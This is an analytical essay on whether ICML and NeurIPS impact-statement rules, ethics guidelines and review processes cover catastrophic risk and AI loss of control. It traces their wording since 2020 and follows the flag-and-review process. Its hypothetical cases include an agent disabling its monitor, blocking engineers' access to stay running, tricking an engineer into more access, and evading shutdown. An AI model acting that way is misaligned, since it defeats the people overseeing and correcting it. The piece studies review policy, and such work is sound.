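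ICML's exemption isn't limited to general-purpose methods, because the guidance says "some risks" and gives those methods as the main example. An author could therefore argue that loss of control is outside the reasonable scope of a paper on, say, faster training, whatever "applied" means. For an ordinary methods paper, the requirement that a risk be "directly associated" with the method is probably a stronger reason to leave out loss of control than the exemption is, because most papers contribute to at most one of the three conditions for it.

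Some papers raise loss-of-control risks that are not speculative. If an experiment shows an agent disabling its monitor, the risk is directly associated with the method, and neither the application nor the behaviour is speculative. The same is true of a technique designed solely to let a system resist modification. Such papers need the discussion that ICML describes, including a rationale for the authors' decisions. ICML also strongly encourages authors to propose ways to reduce the risk.

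Compared with the NeurIPS Code, ICML's exemption is wider in one respect. NeurIPS covers foreseeable harm under its safety heading, whereas ICML exempts risks from applications that are unforeseeable *or* speculative, so a risk that an author can foresee may still qualify. But the word "comprehensively" narrows the exemption. If authors need not address a risk comprehensively, they should presumably still address it briefly, and a single sentence acknowledging that long-running agents are harder to supervise would be enough.

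The ready-made impact statement largely cancels that implication. An author can treat loss of control as well established, because the field has discussed it for years, and use the two sentences that ICML supplies, or call it speculative and rely on the exemption. The two positions are compatible, since an idea can be familiar while the prediction remains unproven. In practice, a paper on a general-purpose method can leave out loss of control, and its author will still have an answer for any reviewer who objects.

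### The EU AI Act

Under legal compliance, ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the EU AI Act "where applicable". In 2024, ICML gave only the EU's data protection law, copyright and terms of use as examples of legal issues. It added the Act to the top of that list in 2025. On its 2026 page, ICML still says that the ban on certain AI systems "comes into force on February 2, 2025", which suggests that the organisers reused the passage without revising it.

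ICML summarises eight banned practices:

- harmful manipulation by subliminal or deceptive means;
- harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability;
- unfavourable treatment of people on the basis of their social behaviour or personality;
- predicting from someone's personality that they will commit a crime;
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping;
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions;
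- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- collecting live biometric information in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

Most of the listed practices are things an organisation does to individuals with a system that works as planned. They have little to do with mass deaths or with a system that its owner can't stop. The ban on manipulation comes closest to covering those risks. ICML's summary applies it to "AI systems that manipulate individuals' decisions". That wording would fit a model that tricked an engineer into giving it more access, with serious results, but few people would look for a rule about escaping AI systems in a list that is otherwise mostly about profiling and biometrics.

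ICML doesn't mention the Act's separate duties on systemic risk, which would have been more relevant because, under the EU's Code of Practice, they include managing loss of control. ICML may have left them out because they apply to very few companies, and most people who submit to ICML work elsewhere.

ICML's general sentence about compliance isn't limited to the banned practices, so in principle it covers the systemic-risk duties whenever they apply to an author's employer. A reviewer who knew the Act well could tick "Legal Compliance" for a paper that presented a very large new model and gave no sign of a risk assessment. The flag might not lead to anything, because the duties fall on the company and a conference paper doesn't have to show whether the company has met them. For everyone else, the omission mainly affects what they learn. An author who knows the Act only from ICML's page would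 think it deals with manipulation, profiling and biometrics, and wouldn't learn that European law also treats losing control of an AI model as a risk that developers must manage.

### The pointer to the NeurIPS Code

At the end of the page, ICML refers readers to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics for "a fuller discussion of these categories". If this reference made the whole Code part of ICML's rules, ICML authors would also have to consider foreseeable injury and death, which the Code covers under its safety heading.

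ICML tells authors that they must follow its guidelines, which it describes as adapted from the Code, so it is reasonable to consult the Code when ICML's wording is vague. A reviewer who wanted to show that mass deaths count as an "inappropriate impact" could cite the Code's safety heading, and it would be odd for ICML to reply that a Code it recommends is irrelevant.

ICML recommends the NeurIPS Code for a fuller discussion of ICML's own categories of harm, which don't include safety and don't correspond neatly to the Code's eight headings. The recommendation helps a reviewer interpret ICML's categories, but it doesn't make the Code a rule or give authors any new duty. If the two texts conflict, ICML's should prevail, so an author could still cite its exemption for speculative applications in response to a concern drawn from the Code.

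It also gives NeurIPS control over part of ICML's guidance. ICML doesn't say which version of the Code it means. The menu on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page still links "Code of Ethics" to a page with a 2023 address, so for now authors at both conferences are directed to much the same text. If NeurIPS rewrote its safety heading to include loss of control, ICML's "fuller discussion" would include it too, without any decision by ICML.

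### The 2027 conference

This wording is all from the 2026 conference, which took place in July. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by the organisers Huang, Mairal and colleagues, announces the release of the next conference's call for papers. According to ICML, abstracts are due on January 14, 2027 and full papers on January 22. The announcement's title mentions only peer review, which is no evidence that the research ethics rules have changed, but authors preparing a paper for January should still check the impact statement rule in the 2027 call before reusing the 2026 wording.

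## How has the wording changed since 2020?

NeurIPS wrote the key sentence of ICML's impact statement rule for its own 2020 conference and dropped the requirement a year later. ICML then adopted almost the same wording for 2024. Organisers produced much of the present guidance this way, by reusing an earlier text and changing a few words. Some of those changes affect whether the rules cover catastrophic risk and loss of control. NeurIPS came closest to addressing loss of control in 2023, when it gave reviewers a principle about switching off systems that misbehave.

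### The 2018 proposal and the 2020 requirement

In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) called on peer reviewers in computing to make authors consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". They complained that researchers advertised the benefits of their work and ignored the harms. Their opening list of harms includes lost jobs, eroded privacy, fake video that threatens democracy, and very low pay for crowdworkers. The deadliest harm on the list is thousands of extra road deaths, which they attribute to mobile devices, and none of the harms involves a system that people can't stop.

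Their test for a "reasonable" impact was easy to meet, though. As a starting point, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. Loss of control would probably pass that test today, at least for papers on autonomous agents. They also expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make uncertain predictions when they promise benefits, so it is fair to ask them to predict harms too.

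The NeurIPS *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement of their work's "potential broader impact", including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement had its own section, which didn't count towards the page limit. The call didn't list which harms to cover, and it didn't exempt general-purpose methods. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the discussion didn't apply to their work.

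This version is the easiest to read as including catastrophe and loss of control, because either would be a future societal consequence. But little in it would have made an author think of them. The best hint was in a separate announcement, quoted by Prunkl and colleagues, in which the organisers wrote of considering "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure".

Ofer (2020) reported the new wording in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, posted on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One commenter hoped the required statements would gradually make safety work more accepted in the field. Another warned that without guidance on how to analyse consequences, "people will think of wildly different things". Prunkl and colleagues also listed the lack of guidance among the requirement's main problems, along with the difficulty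 of foreseeing how others will use foundational research.

The 2020 call also allowed NeurIPS to reject papers on ethical grounds, for instance if their methods, applications or data had "a primary purpose of harm or injury". The weapons clause in the present Code is stricter because it leaves the organisers no discretion, but the 2020 wording covered any kind of harm. It would have applied to a paper on a self-spreading program designed to wreck other people's computers and resist removal. The weapons clause doesn't cover such a program because it isn't lethal, so a reviewer today would have to rely on the Code's ban on facilitating illegal activity.

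### The checklist and the first guidelines

The 2021 program chairs replaced the separate statement with the paper checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new question was about "potential negative societal impact". The chairs dropped the word "future" and the instruction to discuss positive outcomes. Authors could put the discussion wherever they liked, but it now counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

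*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) describes the 2020 requirement as removed, while *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (Blodgett, Diakopoulos et al., 2022) says NeurIPS still encouraged a statement but no longer required one. The 2023 question, quoted in full in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica Hullman, 2024), begins "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" and still mentions only negative impacts. Question 10 on the current checklist again covers both positive and negative impacts.

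The examples probably mattered more than these changes. Beygelzimer and colleagues mentioned malicious or unintended uses such as disinformation and surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, fairness, privacy and security. Today's question 10 gives much the same examples. Authors had to think of possible harms unaided in 2020, but since 2021 they have had a list that would rarely lead them to consider mass deaths or runaway systems.

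NeurIPS also issued its first public ethics guidelines in 2021. Before then, according to *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Samy Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021), it had published nothing on which practices or outcomes it considered ethically relevant. (Samy Bengio is not the Bengio of *International AI Safety Report 2026*.) A committee wrote the guidelines, starting from notes the organisers had given the 2020 ethics reviewers. One part covered research practice, and another covered harm to society, where authors were to comment on "foreseeable applications".

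*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal known as TMLR, adapted these guidelines in 2022, and its version is a good guide to the early wording. It has seven questions on harm to society. Two of them bear on catastrophe and loss of control, and they fared differently when NeurIPS wrote its Code:

- **Accidents.** TMLR's question is whether applications could "cause serious accidents or open security vulnerabilities" once deployed. NeurIPS has nearly the same words under the Code's security heading.
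- **Injury.** TMLR's question is whether the work could "directly facilitate injury to living beings", for example as part of a weapon. Under the Code's safety heading this became a question about foreseeable situations in which a technology can "harm, injure or kill people" by direct application, side effects or misuse.

The second change widened the text considerably. "Directly" no longer limits the whole question, and death, misuse and side effects are new. Readers can now count loss of control as a side effect. But the Code has no heading to replace TMLR's question about damage to people's livelihoods, for instance through automation, although lost jobs were among the first harms that Hecht and colleagues named.

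TMLR also tells authors to discuss the consequences of their work "while avoiding excessive speculation". The AutoML Conference, a smaller meeting on automating machine learning, uses the same phrase. Both venues base their guidelines on those of NeurIPS, so the phrase probably comes from an early NeurIPS text. It might well have led a cautious author to cut a paragraph on loss of control. NeurIPS didn't include the phrase in its 2023 guidelines for reviewers.

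NeurIPS next added the misuse of algorithms "to produce contradictory results" to its guidelines, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). The phrase is obscure, but the 2023 version gives the example that machine learning methods for discovering drugs can also help design biochemical weapons, so "contradictory" seems to mean contrary to the method's purpose. This example is NeurIPS's plainest reference to a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people. It remains in the NeurIPS Code only as the title of an article under further reading.

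Luccioni and colleagues also mention the first draft of a provisional code of ethics, released in 2022. NeurIPS adopted the final Code in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Samy Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, called it "an initial version that will evolve over time" as people develop new approaches and applications.

### "Governable AI" in 2023

In the year it adopted the Code, NeurIPS also published longer guidelines for reviewers, which it wanted authors to use as well. The Code was the "minimal standard" for every paper, and the guidelines added a framework of six principles for managing risk: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable and trustworthy AI.

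Under the fifth principle, "Governable AI", designers should build AI capabilities to fulfil their intended functions and to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. There should also be an "ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The Governable AI principle is much closer to loss of control than anything in the Code. It leaves little room to argue about the agent that blocks engineers' access to keep a website running, because the system is behaving in a way its designers didn't intend and they can't turn it off. Under the Code, an author can still argue about whether that is a side effect or an accident. The principle also doesn't depend on anyone being hurt, so it covers the early stage of a loss of control, when the agent has evaded its operators but hasn't yet done any damage.

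The principle still doesn't mention the risk. It describes a safeguard, the off switch, and an author could satisfy it by stating that a system has one, without considering whether a capable system might interfere with the switch. Like the Code's security heading, the principle applies only to "deployed" systems.

It is less clear what anyone had to do about this principle. NeurIPS repeats it near the end of the guidelines, then asks reviewers whether the authors have considered if their work "promotes or obfuscates deception" or has unintended consequences that make the application untrustworthy. The question is unusual because a reviewer could take "deception" to include a model that misleads its own developers. But it doesn't mention deactivation. That comes in the next paragraph, on misuse, where NeurIPS says that "one may wish to consider" whether it is possible to restrict a system's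 distribution, disengage it or deactivate it, which makes this step optional. The same part of the guidelines ends by saying that ethics should "guide, not limit" scientific discovery.

The principle originated outside machine learning research. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its own use of AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first five in the NeurIPS framework have the same names in the same order, and the definition of "governable" is the Department's almost word for word. NeurIPS added "trustworthy" and didn't list the Department among its references.

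This origin helps explain why the principle fits conference papers badly. The Department wrote it for an organisation that decides which systems to put into service and can require that its staff be able to shut them down. The Department's version names the Department as the one designing and engineering the systems, but NeurIPS removed that subject without replacing it. Researchers who propose a new training algorithm usually deploy nothing, and an algorithm has no off switch. A reviewer could sensibly apply the principle to a paper that presents a working agent or robot, but it would be hard to know what would satisfy it for a general-purpose method.

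The principle doesn't seem to have spread. The AutoML Conference says it based its guidelines on the NeurIPS page for 2023, but the guidelines include neither the six principles nor the question about biochemical weapons. Their list of harms is close to TMLR's, so the organisers may have worked from an older text or cut the newer parts.

NeurIPS's own later documents don't repeat it either. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), reviewers are to assess papers for risks in at least one of eight areas. One is "Safety and security", with the misuse of autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as examples. These all involve what people do with AI, and there is no mention of unintended behaviour or deactivation. This doesn't prove that NeurIPS withdrew the principle, since the 2024 page also refers reviewers to a separate set of Ethics Review Guidelines for details.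 But a reviewer who read only the 2024 page and the Code would not find the idea that authors should consider how to turn a system off.

### ICML in 2024 and 2025

ICML introduced its impact statement for the 2024 conference. It reused the sentence about "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" from NeurIPS 2020, but left out the instruction to discuss both positive and negative outcomes and supplied the ready-made statement. Hullman joked at the time that this statement sounded like what authors would be thinking anyway, that their work matters so much, on so many levels, but unfortunately they are out of space. ICML has hardly changed the ready-made statement since, apart from correcting a grammatical error for 2026.

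ICML's guidance on research ethics changed much more. In 2024 it was part of ICML's *Publication Ethics* page, and its main rule was a quotation from NeurIPS's ethics guidelines. ICML now describes its guidance as adapted from the Code, but the quoted sentence isn't in the Code. It is in TMLR's adaptation and the 2023 reviewer guidelines. For 2025, ICML rewrote the sentence and several of the examples.

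| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | "whenever there are risks associated with" the work | "when there are risks directly associated with" the work |
| What authors should explain | "the rationale of their decision and potential mitigations" | "a thoughtful discussion including a rationale of their decisions" |
| Ways to reduce the risk | Expected, as part of the explanation | "Strongly encouraged", "whenever feasible" |
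| General-purpose methods | No exemption | Risks from "unforeseeable or speculative" uses "need not be addressed comprehensively" |
| Papers where bias is a concern | Should ideally analyse it | The same, if the analysis is "feasible and within a reasonable scope" |
| Papers on weapons and other human rights issues | Should "include reasonable recommendations to mitigate those risks" | "May also suggest reasonable recommendations", where appropriate |

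Nearly every change reduces the demands on authors. The exceptions are the words "thoughtful discussion", which previously applied only to papers on human rights issues, and the new material on the EU AI Act. ICML carried the 2025 wording over to 2026 with only small corrections.

The 2024 rule was considerably more useful to a reviewer worried about loss of control than the wording used from 2025. If a paper presented a training method that lets agents work for days without human input, the reviewer could have pointed out a risk associated with the method and asked the authors for potential mitigations. "Associated" is a weak requirement, so a method that only contributed to a larger danger would arguably have met it. Under the later wording, the authors could reply that the risk wasn't directly associated with their method, that it depended on speculative uses, or that no mitigation was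 feasible.

In practice, the difference may have been smaller. ICML's 2024 call for papers let authors use the ready-made statement, and most authors probably read the call more closely than the ethics page. In its paper guidelines that year, which were based on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist, ICML asked whether authors had discussed negative societal impacts, "for example, disinformation, privacy, fairness". So the ethics page gave authors a broad duty, but the call gave them a quick way to meet the impact statement rule, and the guidelines listed fairly ordinary harms. The 2025 revision removed much of this tension by bringing the ethics page closer to what the call already allowed.

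ICML gives no reason for the revision on either year's page. The only dated update on the 2025 page, from July 11, concerns hidden prompts meant to influence language models used in reviewing.

In 2025, ICML also added a link to a NeurIPS 2020 post with tips on impact statements. The revision notes in its call for papers date the addition to May 8, more than three months after that year's deadline for full papers. ICML doesn't name the post. One guide that fits the description is by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and a commenter on Hullman's post recommends it for its "pretty structured guidance". Any such post concerns a requirement that NeurIPS abandoned in 2021. Even if the linked post discusses long-term or catastrophic risk, ICML offers it only as advice, so the link doesn't require anyone to consider those risks.

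ICML's flagging categories also have a precedent at NeurIPS. Luccioni and colleagues list seven categories of expertise that NeurIPS used for its ethics reviewers in 2022. Six have the same titles as ICML's categories, and both lists give "human rights concerns" as the example of inappropriate applications and impact. The seventh, "Data and Algorithm Evaluation", has no counterpart at ICML. None of the seven mentions safety. By 2024 NeurIPS had a different list for its ethics reviewers that included "Safety and security", but ICML still uses the older categories.

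## Can a reviewer flag a paper for loss-of-control risk, and what happens next?

A reviewer at either conference can flag a paper for loss-of-control risk, because no rule excludes the subject. But neither review form mentions it, so reviewers have to think of the risk themselves and flag it under another category. NeurIPS sends flagged papers to ethics reviewers, who can comment on them but not reject them. At ICML, an area chair first decides whether the flag needs any action.

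The imagined paper from earlier describes a training method that lets software agents work for days without human input. Suppose that in a few experiments, an agent switched off its monitoring tool because the tool slowed it down. The authors mention this only as an engineering nuisance, but one reviewer sees it as a warning sign and wants to raise it.

The reviewer could easily have missed the incident. NeurIPS and ICML both let reviewers skip the supplementary material, so if the authors had described it only there, perhaps nobody would have asked about it.

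### The NeurIPS review form

The NeurIPS form has ten boxes for ethical concerns. One is for papers with no concerns or very minor ones, and another, "Clear major concern", is for problems that the reviewer can judge without an expert. The remaining eight are for major concerns on which the reviewer wants an expert's opinion:

- improper treatment of people who take part in a study;
- privacy, consent and copyright in data;
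- data that are poor or unrepresentative;
- safety and security;
- discrimination, bias and other unfairness;
- deception and harassment;
- harm to the environment;
- human rights, including surveillance.

"Safety and security" is the closest category to loss of control, because the Code's headings on safety and security can be read to include unintended behaviour. Under "Deception and harassment", the Code covers fraud, impersonation and hate speech, so that category is a poor fit even if the agent also hid what it did.

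Unlike ICML, NeurIPS has no box for other concerns. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* reports that NeurIPS 2023 removed the "I don't know" option for unsure reviewers and began requiring main-track reviewers to name at least one specific area when they flagged a paper.

The form also sets a high threshold. NeurIPS tells reviewers that asking for an ethics review means the paper has potential concerns that "would constitute rejection if they are substantiated". The reviewer in this example may only want the authors to discuss what happened, and little in the Code would justify rejecting the paper over it. A reviewer who took the form literally might therefore not flag the paper.

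Elsewhere in the handbook, NeurIPS says that flags are for "potential violations" of the Code. A potential violation is a little easier to argue here because authors should communicate the known consequences of their research, and these authors knew that their agents sometimes disabled the monitor. If the paper had reported no such incident, the reviewer would have to argue that the authors should have anticipated one.

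Reviewers who flag a major concern also must not lower their score before the ethics review. The rule presumably stops a paper from losing marks over a suspicion that an expert might dismiss. But it makes scoring awkward, because NeurIPS reserves its top two scores for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations". If the agents paper is technically excellent, the reviewer has to either give a score whose description doesn't quite fit or mark the paper down early. It is probably best to score the technical work first and revise the score after the ethics reviewers comment.

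### Concerns that don't need an expert

NeurIPS gives two examples of clear concerns: a paper on increasing the lethality of autonomous weapons, which violates the Code, and a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method". In such cases the reviewer doesn't need an ethics review and should raise the concern with the area chair, giving the details under strengths and weaknesses in the review.

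In its dual-use example, NeurIPS says reviewers must decide whether to ask for changes in the final version or to reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it to another conference. It compares the failure to mention a dual use to any other flaw that authors could fix. So if a paper presented a method for designing toxic molecules and never mentioned weapons, a reviewer could recommend rejection without consulting an ethics reviewer.

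This is the best support in the NeurIPS process for a reviewer worried about catastrophic misuse. It helps less with loss of control, because "dual use" usually means that people can use the same research for good or bad purposes, and when an agent disables its monitor, nobody is using it for a bad purpose. The two cases are only examples, though, so a reviewer who knows the subject well could reasonably call the incident a clear concern too.

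Authors could cite two NeurIPS assurances in reply. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the paper checklist is typically not a reason for rejection, and question 10 excuses papers on generic algorithms from discussing remote harms. But NeurIPS also advises that a missing dual-use discussion can justify rejection, and it doesn't explain how this fits with the two assurances. The area chair would have to decide.

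A reviewer can also raise the concern outside the ethics boxes, under the form's question about whether the authors have adequately addressed the "limitations and implications" of their work. If they haven't, reviewers should suggest improvements. The reviewer could ask how often agents disabled the monitor, under what conditions, and whether they still did so when the tool ran on a separate machine. These are ordinary scientific questions, and the authors can answer them without agreeing that their method is dangerous. This is probably the most effective approach for many papers, but it wouldn't send the paper to an ethics reviewer.

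### From the flag to the decision

If the reviewer does tick "Safety and security", the paper goes to the ethics reviewers. In 2026 the main reviews were due on June 25, according to the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines for the Evaluations & Datasets track, which follows the main track's schedule. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) set July 6 to 20 as the main period for ethics reviews. Authors received their reviews on July 22 and had until July 27 to reply, followed by a week of discussion that included them.

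NeurIPS kept emergency ethics reviewers available until August 13, but the discussion with authors ended on August 3. An ethics review that arrived after August 3 could have influenced the decision without the authors being able to respond.

The most detailed instructions to ethics reviewers are in the 2024 guidelines, where NeurIPS treats a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists. The ethics reviewer's job is to "validate or disprove this claim" and say whether the authors have done enough about the risk. NeurIPS expects some flagged papers to have no ethical problem. Authors don't have to eliminate a risk, and ethics reviewers can suggest further ways to reduce it.

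These instructions work well for a question such as whether participants gave consent, but a loss-of-control flag is harder to validate or disprove. An ethics reviewer can confirm from the paper that an agent disabled its monitor, but can't confirm or refute a claim that the method makes a serious loss of control more likely in future. The practical course is to check what happened and recommend something proportionate, such as reporting every such incident, running the monitor where the agent can't reach it, or delaying release of the trained agents until the authors understand the behaviour. NeurIPS gives "I would like to see a discussion on risk X" as an example of a clear request, and most ethics reviewers would probably write that here.

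Ethics reviewers can also raise concerns that nobody flagged. The 2024 guidelines describe the review as limited to the risks that the main reviewers flagged, but include additional concerns in the list of questions to answer. So if someone had flagged the agents paper because its training data included private emails, the ethics reviewer could also have raised the disabled monitor. This helps only with papers that reach an ethics reviewer.

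In 2026, a paper may not always need a flag to go to ethics review. In their call for ethics reviewers, Chen and Lakkaraju (2024) wrote that ethics review takes place "only when" the program committee flags a concern. The NeurIPS call for 2026 uses "mainly when" instead. It doesn't describe the other circumstances, but the new wording leaves room for the organisers to send a paper to ethics review themselves.

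The ethics reviewers' comments go to the authors, the main reviewers and the area chair. According to NeurIPS, the reviewers and the area chair consider the comments when they discuss the paper but don't have to follow them. The program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds in "extreme cases", whatever its scientific quality. In 2023, only area chairs could make such rejections, based on the ethics reviewers' recommendations.

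NeurIPS is unlikely to reject the agents paper on these grounds. In its 2026 call, it says that ethics review is not a "disciplinary or punitive process" and that it rejects papers only rarely, for gross violations of the Code. In those cases, it has given the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Most likely, the authors would add a paragraph to the final version, because they can't upload a revised paper while answering reviewers.

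The public might never learn about the ethics review. NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers, but it doesn't publicly label papers as flagged, and authors decide whether to publish their ethics reviews. If a reviewer raises loss of control under strengths and weaknesses, that comment becomes public if NeurIPS accepts the paper. If the reviewer instead ticks "Safety and security" and leaves the explanation to an expert, the authors can keep that explanation private.

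### Penalties after publication

Anyone can also report a violation of the Code after the conference through an email hotline. NeurIPS may then revoke publication, remove the people responsible from its reviewing system, give their names to related conferences, or impose sanctions at future meetings.

These penalties seem to have been written for collusion among authors and reviewers. They include informing the home institutions of "the colluding parties", a phrase that also appears in the handbook's penalties for that offence, so NeurIPS probably copied the list from there. The penalties suit deliberate misconduct much better than a failure to foresee what an AI system might do. An author who concealed a dangerous incident might deserve them, but one who considered the risk and wrongly dismissed it would have done what most of the Code requires.

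### Who reviews the ethics of a paper

NeurIPS recruits volunteers as ethics reviewers. For 2026, they signed up through an online form and agreed to review up to five papers each. The call for volunteers mentions no particular field or qualification. The main ethics review period overlapped with ICML's meeting from July 6 to 11, so volunteers who attended ICML had considerably less time to review.

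NeurIPS has described the expertise it wanted more fully in other years. In *NeurIPS 2023 Call for Ethics Reviewers*, Poland, Chen and Mackey (2023) sought people who could assess papers in at least one of seven areas. Six were specific, such as data provenance, fairness, law, and security and privacy. The seventh was "any other aspects of AI ethics", so a specialist in loss of control could have volunteered under it. In 2024, NeurIPS listed the same eight areas as the current review form, with no category for anything else.

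The only detailed breakdown of the volunteers' expertise is from 2021, when NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, reported these numbers, with some people counted in more than one area:

| Area of expertise | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 47 |
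| Responsible research practice | 45 |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 43 |
| Privacy and security | 34 |
| Research integrity | 24 |
| Legal compliance | 13 |

Nobody counted expertise in catastrophic risk or loss of control, because the organisers based their categories on common issues from the previous year and on what they expected people to flag. Such omissions tend to persist, because if few people flag a risk one year, the next year's form is less likely to have a box for it and the organisers have less reason to look for people who understand it.

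The pool has changed a lot since then. Luccioni and colleagues reported that in 2022 the organisers invited 328 people with expertise in AI ethics, and 128 agreed to take part. In 2023 NeurIPS invited all of them again and added an open call, which brought the number of ethics reviewers to 396. Some of today's volunteers may well know about loss of control, but nothing in the published process ensures that one of them receives the agents paper. In 2021 an algorithm matched flagged papers to ethics reviewers by area of expertise. If NeurIPS still does something similar, a paper flagged under "Safety and security" could easily go to an expert on deepfakes or software vulnerabilities.

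### What an ICML area chair does with a flag

ICML's form has a lower threshold. Reviewers flag a paper if they "believe there are ethical issues" with it, and the form doesn't require the issues to be serious enough to justify rejection. The reviewer of the agents paper could tick "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact" or "Other" and describe the incident. ICML also doesn't forbid reviewers from lowering the score of a paper they flag.

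The flag then goes to the area chair, who has much more control over it than at NeurIPS. ICML (2026) instructs area chairs to choose one of four options for every paper, including papers that nobody flagged.

| Option | When the area chair should choose it | How it might apply to the agents paper |
|---|---|---|
| No action | There is no ethical concern, or the issue isn't serious enough to discuss | The area chair thinks the danger is too remote from the method |
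| Area chair involvement | The reviewers and authors are handling the issue, or the area chair can manage it | The authors agree to report every case in which an agent disabled the monitor |
| Ethics review | Nobody is handling the issue properly and the area chair can't, or the area chair needs advice | The area chair can't tell whether the incident matters |
| Integrity review | The problem is misconduct, such as plagiarism | This would apply only if, for example, the authors had falsified their results |

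The first option, dismissing the flag without further discussion, is the main obstacle to a loss-of-control flag. ICML says an area chair may do this when a paper has no direct connection to the ethical issue. Its example is a reviewer who flags a purely theoretical paper because someone could use the theory for a bad purpose, when the contribution "could equally apply to many other applications". The area chair can also dismiss other flags with a "tenuous connection" to an ethical concern.

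This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a better optimiser is as useful for detecting tumours as for guiding missiles, it would be unfair to blame its inventor for the missiles. But a method that makes agents try to avoid monitoring could cause trouble wherever it is used, whether in a hospital, a bank or a power company. An area chair who understood this might keep the flag open, but ICML's instructions make flags like this easy to dismiss, especially if the paper reports no incident and the reviewer's concern is about what the method might lead to.

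The incident in the agents paper does give the reviewer a direct connection between the method and the concern. An area chair who takes it seriously will probably choose the second option, because ICML expects that authors can often deal with an issue by discussing the risks more fully. No ethics reviewer would then see the paper, and the area chair, who might know little about the subject, would judge whether the new discussion was good enough.

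If the area chair requests an ethics review, they must select the most relevant area of concern so that ICML can find two ethics reviewers with relevant expertise to examine the paper. As at NeurIPS, loss of control has no category of its own, and reviewers with expertise in human rights may find the concern unfamiliar.

The ethics reviewers should suggest remedies where they can, and the area chair must make sure the authors carry them out. If the reviewers find a problem that can't be fixed, an ethics chair joins them as a third reviewer and recommends what to do. The program chairs then decide whether to accept the paper, with advice from the area chair and the ethics chair.

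ICML also leaves little time for ethics review. In 2026 the author response period ran from March 24 to April 7, and area chairs had to submit their recommendations by April 13. ICML promised only to try to return ethics reviews within the response period.

### Permission and duty

At NeurIPS, flagging is mostly optional for reviewers but a duty for area chairs. NeurIPS says in its handbook that reviewers "may" flag a paper, and adds in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers that reviewers are expected to assess papers in the context of the Code as well as on technical merit. Area chairs should "make sure that any questionable papers are flagged". NeurIPS doesn't define "questionable", so an area chair who had never thought about loss of control could let the agents paper through and believe they had done their duty.

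ICML comes closer to imposing a duty on reviewers. The "Prudence" rule in its peer-review ethics policy requires reviewers to tell the area chair about "any information that may be a reason to reject" a paper. Unaddressed ethical considerations can earn a paper ICML's lowest score, so they are a possible reason to reject it. A reviewer who believed that the authors had ignored a serious loss-of-control risk would therefore have to report it. But the duty depends on that belief, so a reviewer who reads about the disabled monitor and is not concerned has broken no rule.

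Both conferences make people consider ethics in general. A NeurIPS reviewer has to tick a box even if there is no concern, and an ICML area chair has to make a choice about each paper. Neither step prompts them to consider loss of control, and the main scoring criteria don't either. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for judging quality, clarity, significance and originality include no question about harm. Reviewers judge significance partly by whether other people are likely to use or build on the work. A method that greatly increased the autonomy of AI agents would score well on significance, and a reviewer following only these criteria would have no reason to ask whether wider use could make the agents harder to control.

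### Training and support

ICML's peer review FAQ (2026) requires reviewers to have research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. It encourages first-time reviewers to find an experienced mentor. Area chairs must be at least as senior as junior faculty, with substantial reviewing experience and broad knowledge of machine learning. None of these qualifications involves ethics or risk assessment. ICML aims to assign each reviewer five or six papers.

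The NeurIPS form links to the Code of Ethics for advice on when to flag a paper. NeurIPS lists harms there and explains how to report violations, but doesn't say when a reviewer should ask for an ethics review.

NeurIPS has known about this problem for some time. After the 2021 ethics review, Samy Bengio and colleagues recommended more extensive guidance and training on which papers to flag. They also reported that the organisers had used keyword searches to find papers that reviewers had missed, such as work that used withdrawn datasets or generated realistic faces, and recommended a more systematic search in future. A keyword search works when a paper names the dataset or application. It might find the agents paper if the text mentioned "disabled monitoring", but would probably miss it if the text called this a "logging failure".

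NeurIPS does tell reviewers in the Evaluations & Datasets track when to flag a paper. They should do so if it appears to raise an issue outlined in the Code and they aren't confident enough to judge how serious the issue is or to suggest remedies. For example, a reviewer might flag a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards if it lacks suitable access restrictions and the reviewer doesn't know the best practice in that field.

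Under this test, a reviewer who wasn't sure whether it was safe to publish a benchmark of how well agents evade shutdown could ask for help without having to prove that the benchmark was dangerous. But the issue must be "outlined" in the Code, which doesn't mention loss of control. The reviewer would have to explain the concern as a question of safety or security, and none of the examples NeurIPS gives involves an AI system's own behaviour.

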